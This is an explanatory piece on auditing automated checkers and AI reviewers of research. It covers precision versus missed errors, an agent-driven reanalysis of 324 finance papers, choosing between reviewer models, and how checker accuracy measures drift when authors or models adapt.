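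Published accuracy figures often cover only one kind of error. The biomedical checker had a precision of 91%, meaning that 91% of the references it called fabricated really were. This suggests that about 3,700 of the 4,046 references it flagged are fabricated, but precision doesn't measure how many fabricated references it missed. To estimate that, auditors would have to check references that it passed.

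### Reanalysing a whole literature

AI agents can now also rerun studies on a scale that human teams could hardly manage. In *An AI-Powered Multiverse Analysis of Empirical Finance Research*, Gao and Xiao (2026) used agents to reanalyse 324 papers about natural experiments, such as a change in trading rules that affected some companies and not others. Human teams in an earlier project took an average of 13 working days to reproduce a paper and test its robustness. At that pace, 324 papers would take about 4,200 working days.

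The agents rebuilt the data where necessary and tried to reproduce each paper's main estimate. Then they recalculated it under other defensible choices of sample, outcome and method, for a total of 62,409 versions. They reproduced 42% of the main estimates that claimed an effect in a particular direction. On average, 25% of the versions showed an effect in the paper's claimed direction that was statistically significant at the 10% level.

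Many failures probably came from rebuilding the data differently, so they don't show that 58% of these papers are wrong. The agents reproduced 15 of the 18 estimates (83%) for which they had found the authors' data or code, compared with 39% of the others. Eighteen papers is a small sample, and the Wilson interval is 61% to 94%, but the gap resembles the one in the SCORE survey. Gao and Xiao also point out that a true effect can lose significance under a version that adds noise.

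The agents also made mistakes. Other agents reviewed the code for the alternative versions and found serious or critical errors in it for a large share of the papers. The pipeline fixed all the critical errors, but 69 papers still had a serious one. A two-stage design could estimate how much error remains. Human teams could reproduce a random 30 of the papers in about 390 days, and the differences between their verdicts and the agents' could be used to correct the agents' results. Thirty audits would give a wide margin of error, but they would show whether the 42% is roughly right or mostly reflects failures by the agents.

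### Choosing between checkers

The best checker depends on how the venue will use it. To estimate a failure rate, the venue should choose the checker with the highest squared correlation with the truth. If the checker will change answers, the venue needs to count how many wrong answers it corrects and how many right answers it makes wrong.

*Who Should Verify?* (Bui and Mai, 2026) shows that two AI models with the same test score can differ in how well they review another model's work. Each answered 803 of 1,000 exam questions correctly on its own, then reviewed a third model's answers, of which 786 were correct. One reviewer fixed 93 errors but made 66 correct answers wrong, raising the total to 813. The other fixed 98 but made 122 wrong, lowering the total to 762.

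An audit to choose between reviewers needs to cover only the questions where their final answers differ, since checking a question they answered identically can't show which reviewer is more accurate. It can stop as soon as no other reviewer could catch up with the leader, whatever the remaining correct answers are. Bui and Mai ran a version of this audit that picks the most informative question next. It needed about 223 verified answers on average in the exam study, compared with 239 for the best order fixed in advance. The reviewers it chose were 2.9 percentage points more accurate on new questions than those with the best solo scores. In a second study, of numerical reports, it did no better than choosing by solo scores.

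A venue that audits only the cases where its checkers disagree can learn which checker is more accurate, but not how accurate either one is, because it misses the errors they share. In a set of 48 reports on electricity demand, two procedures disagreed on five. Rechecking those five showed that the procedures were equally accurate, and rechecking all 48 showed that each was right only eight times.

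### Auditing the checker again

A checker's error rates can change once authors know about it. Suppose that next year 180 of 1,000 results would again fail, but 80 of those 180 escape a flag because their authors have learned to avoid one without fixing the fault. The checker now flags 120 results, of which only 20 would fail, and its sensitivity has dropped from 56% to 11%. If the venue uses last year's rates in the Rogan–Gladen correction, its estimate will be slightly below zero, and it may announce that the problem is solved. A new random audit would still give about 18%. It would also show that the flags no longer predict failure, so the best weight for them is close to zero.

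Honest improvement can also distort a test of the checker. In *Better Policies, Worse Verifier Audits*, Cieślak and Łubiński (2026) study checkers that look for one requirement when success depends on two, for example that an answer is in the right format and also correct. The usual way to test such a checker on new output is to ask how often it scores a random success above a random failure, a measure called AUC. A value of 1 is perfect and 0.5 is no better than chance. If *q* is the share of failures that already meet the checker's requirement, then

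$$\text{AUC} = (1-q)\,A_{\text{own}} + q\,A_{\text{cross}}.$$

Here $A_{\text{own}}$ is how well the checker separates successes from failures of its own requirement, and $A_{\text{cross}}$ is how well it separates successes from other failures. A perfect format checker has an $A_{\text{own}}$ of 1 but an $A_{\text{cross}}$ of 0.5, because it can't distinguish a correct answer from a wrong one in the right format. Its AUC is therefore 1 − *q*/2.

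As a model masters the format, *q* rises and the format checker's AUC falls, even though the checker works as well as before. In a test with school mathematics problems, training raised the share of answers in the right format from 42% to 98%, and *q* rose from 0.16 to 0.96. The AUC fell from 0.92 to 0.51, but the checker still separated successes from badly formatted answers almost perfectly, with an $A_{\text{own}}$ above 0.99 before and after training.

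Retraining the checker on the new output can ruin it. Cieślak and Łubiński tested this with checkers that judged whether AI-designed programs for analysing heart signals would fit a device's limits on time and memory. All the checkers started with a perfect AUC. After retraining on new output labelled only by overall success, they scored between 0.52 and 0.91 on the original kind of output, and more unsuitable programs got through. Even with the right labels, one checker fell to 0.77 because the new output contained so few violations to learn from. Mixing old output, with its violations, back into the training data kept every checker at 1.00 on that test. These were small classifiers, so the damage to a large language model could be different.

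A venue should therefore keep a collection of faulty results from past audits and rerun the checker on them after every change to it. Finding enough test cases in new submissions takes more work as authors improve. If only 4% of failures are of the kind the checker looks for, auditors have to examine about 2,500 failing results to find 100 of that kind. The collection has to stay private, or authors could use it to learn what gets past the checker. It also can't contain faults that nobody has thought of yet, so the venue still needs some random audits of new results.
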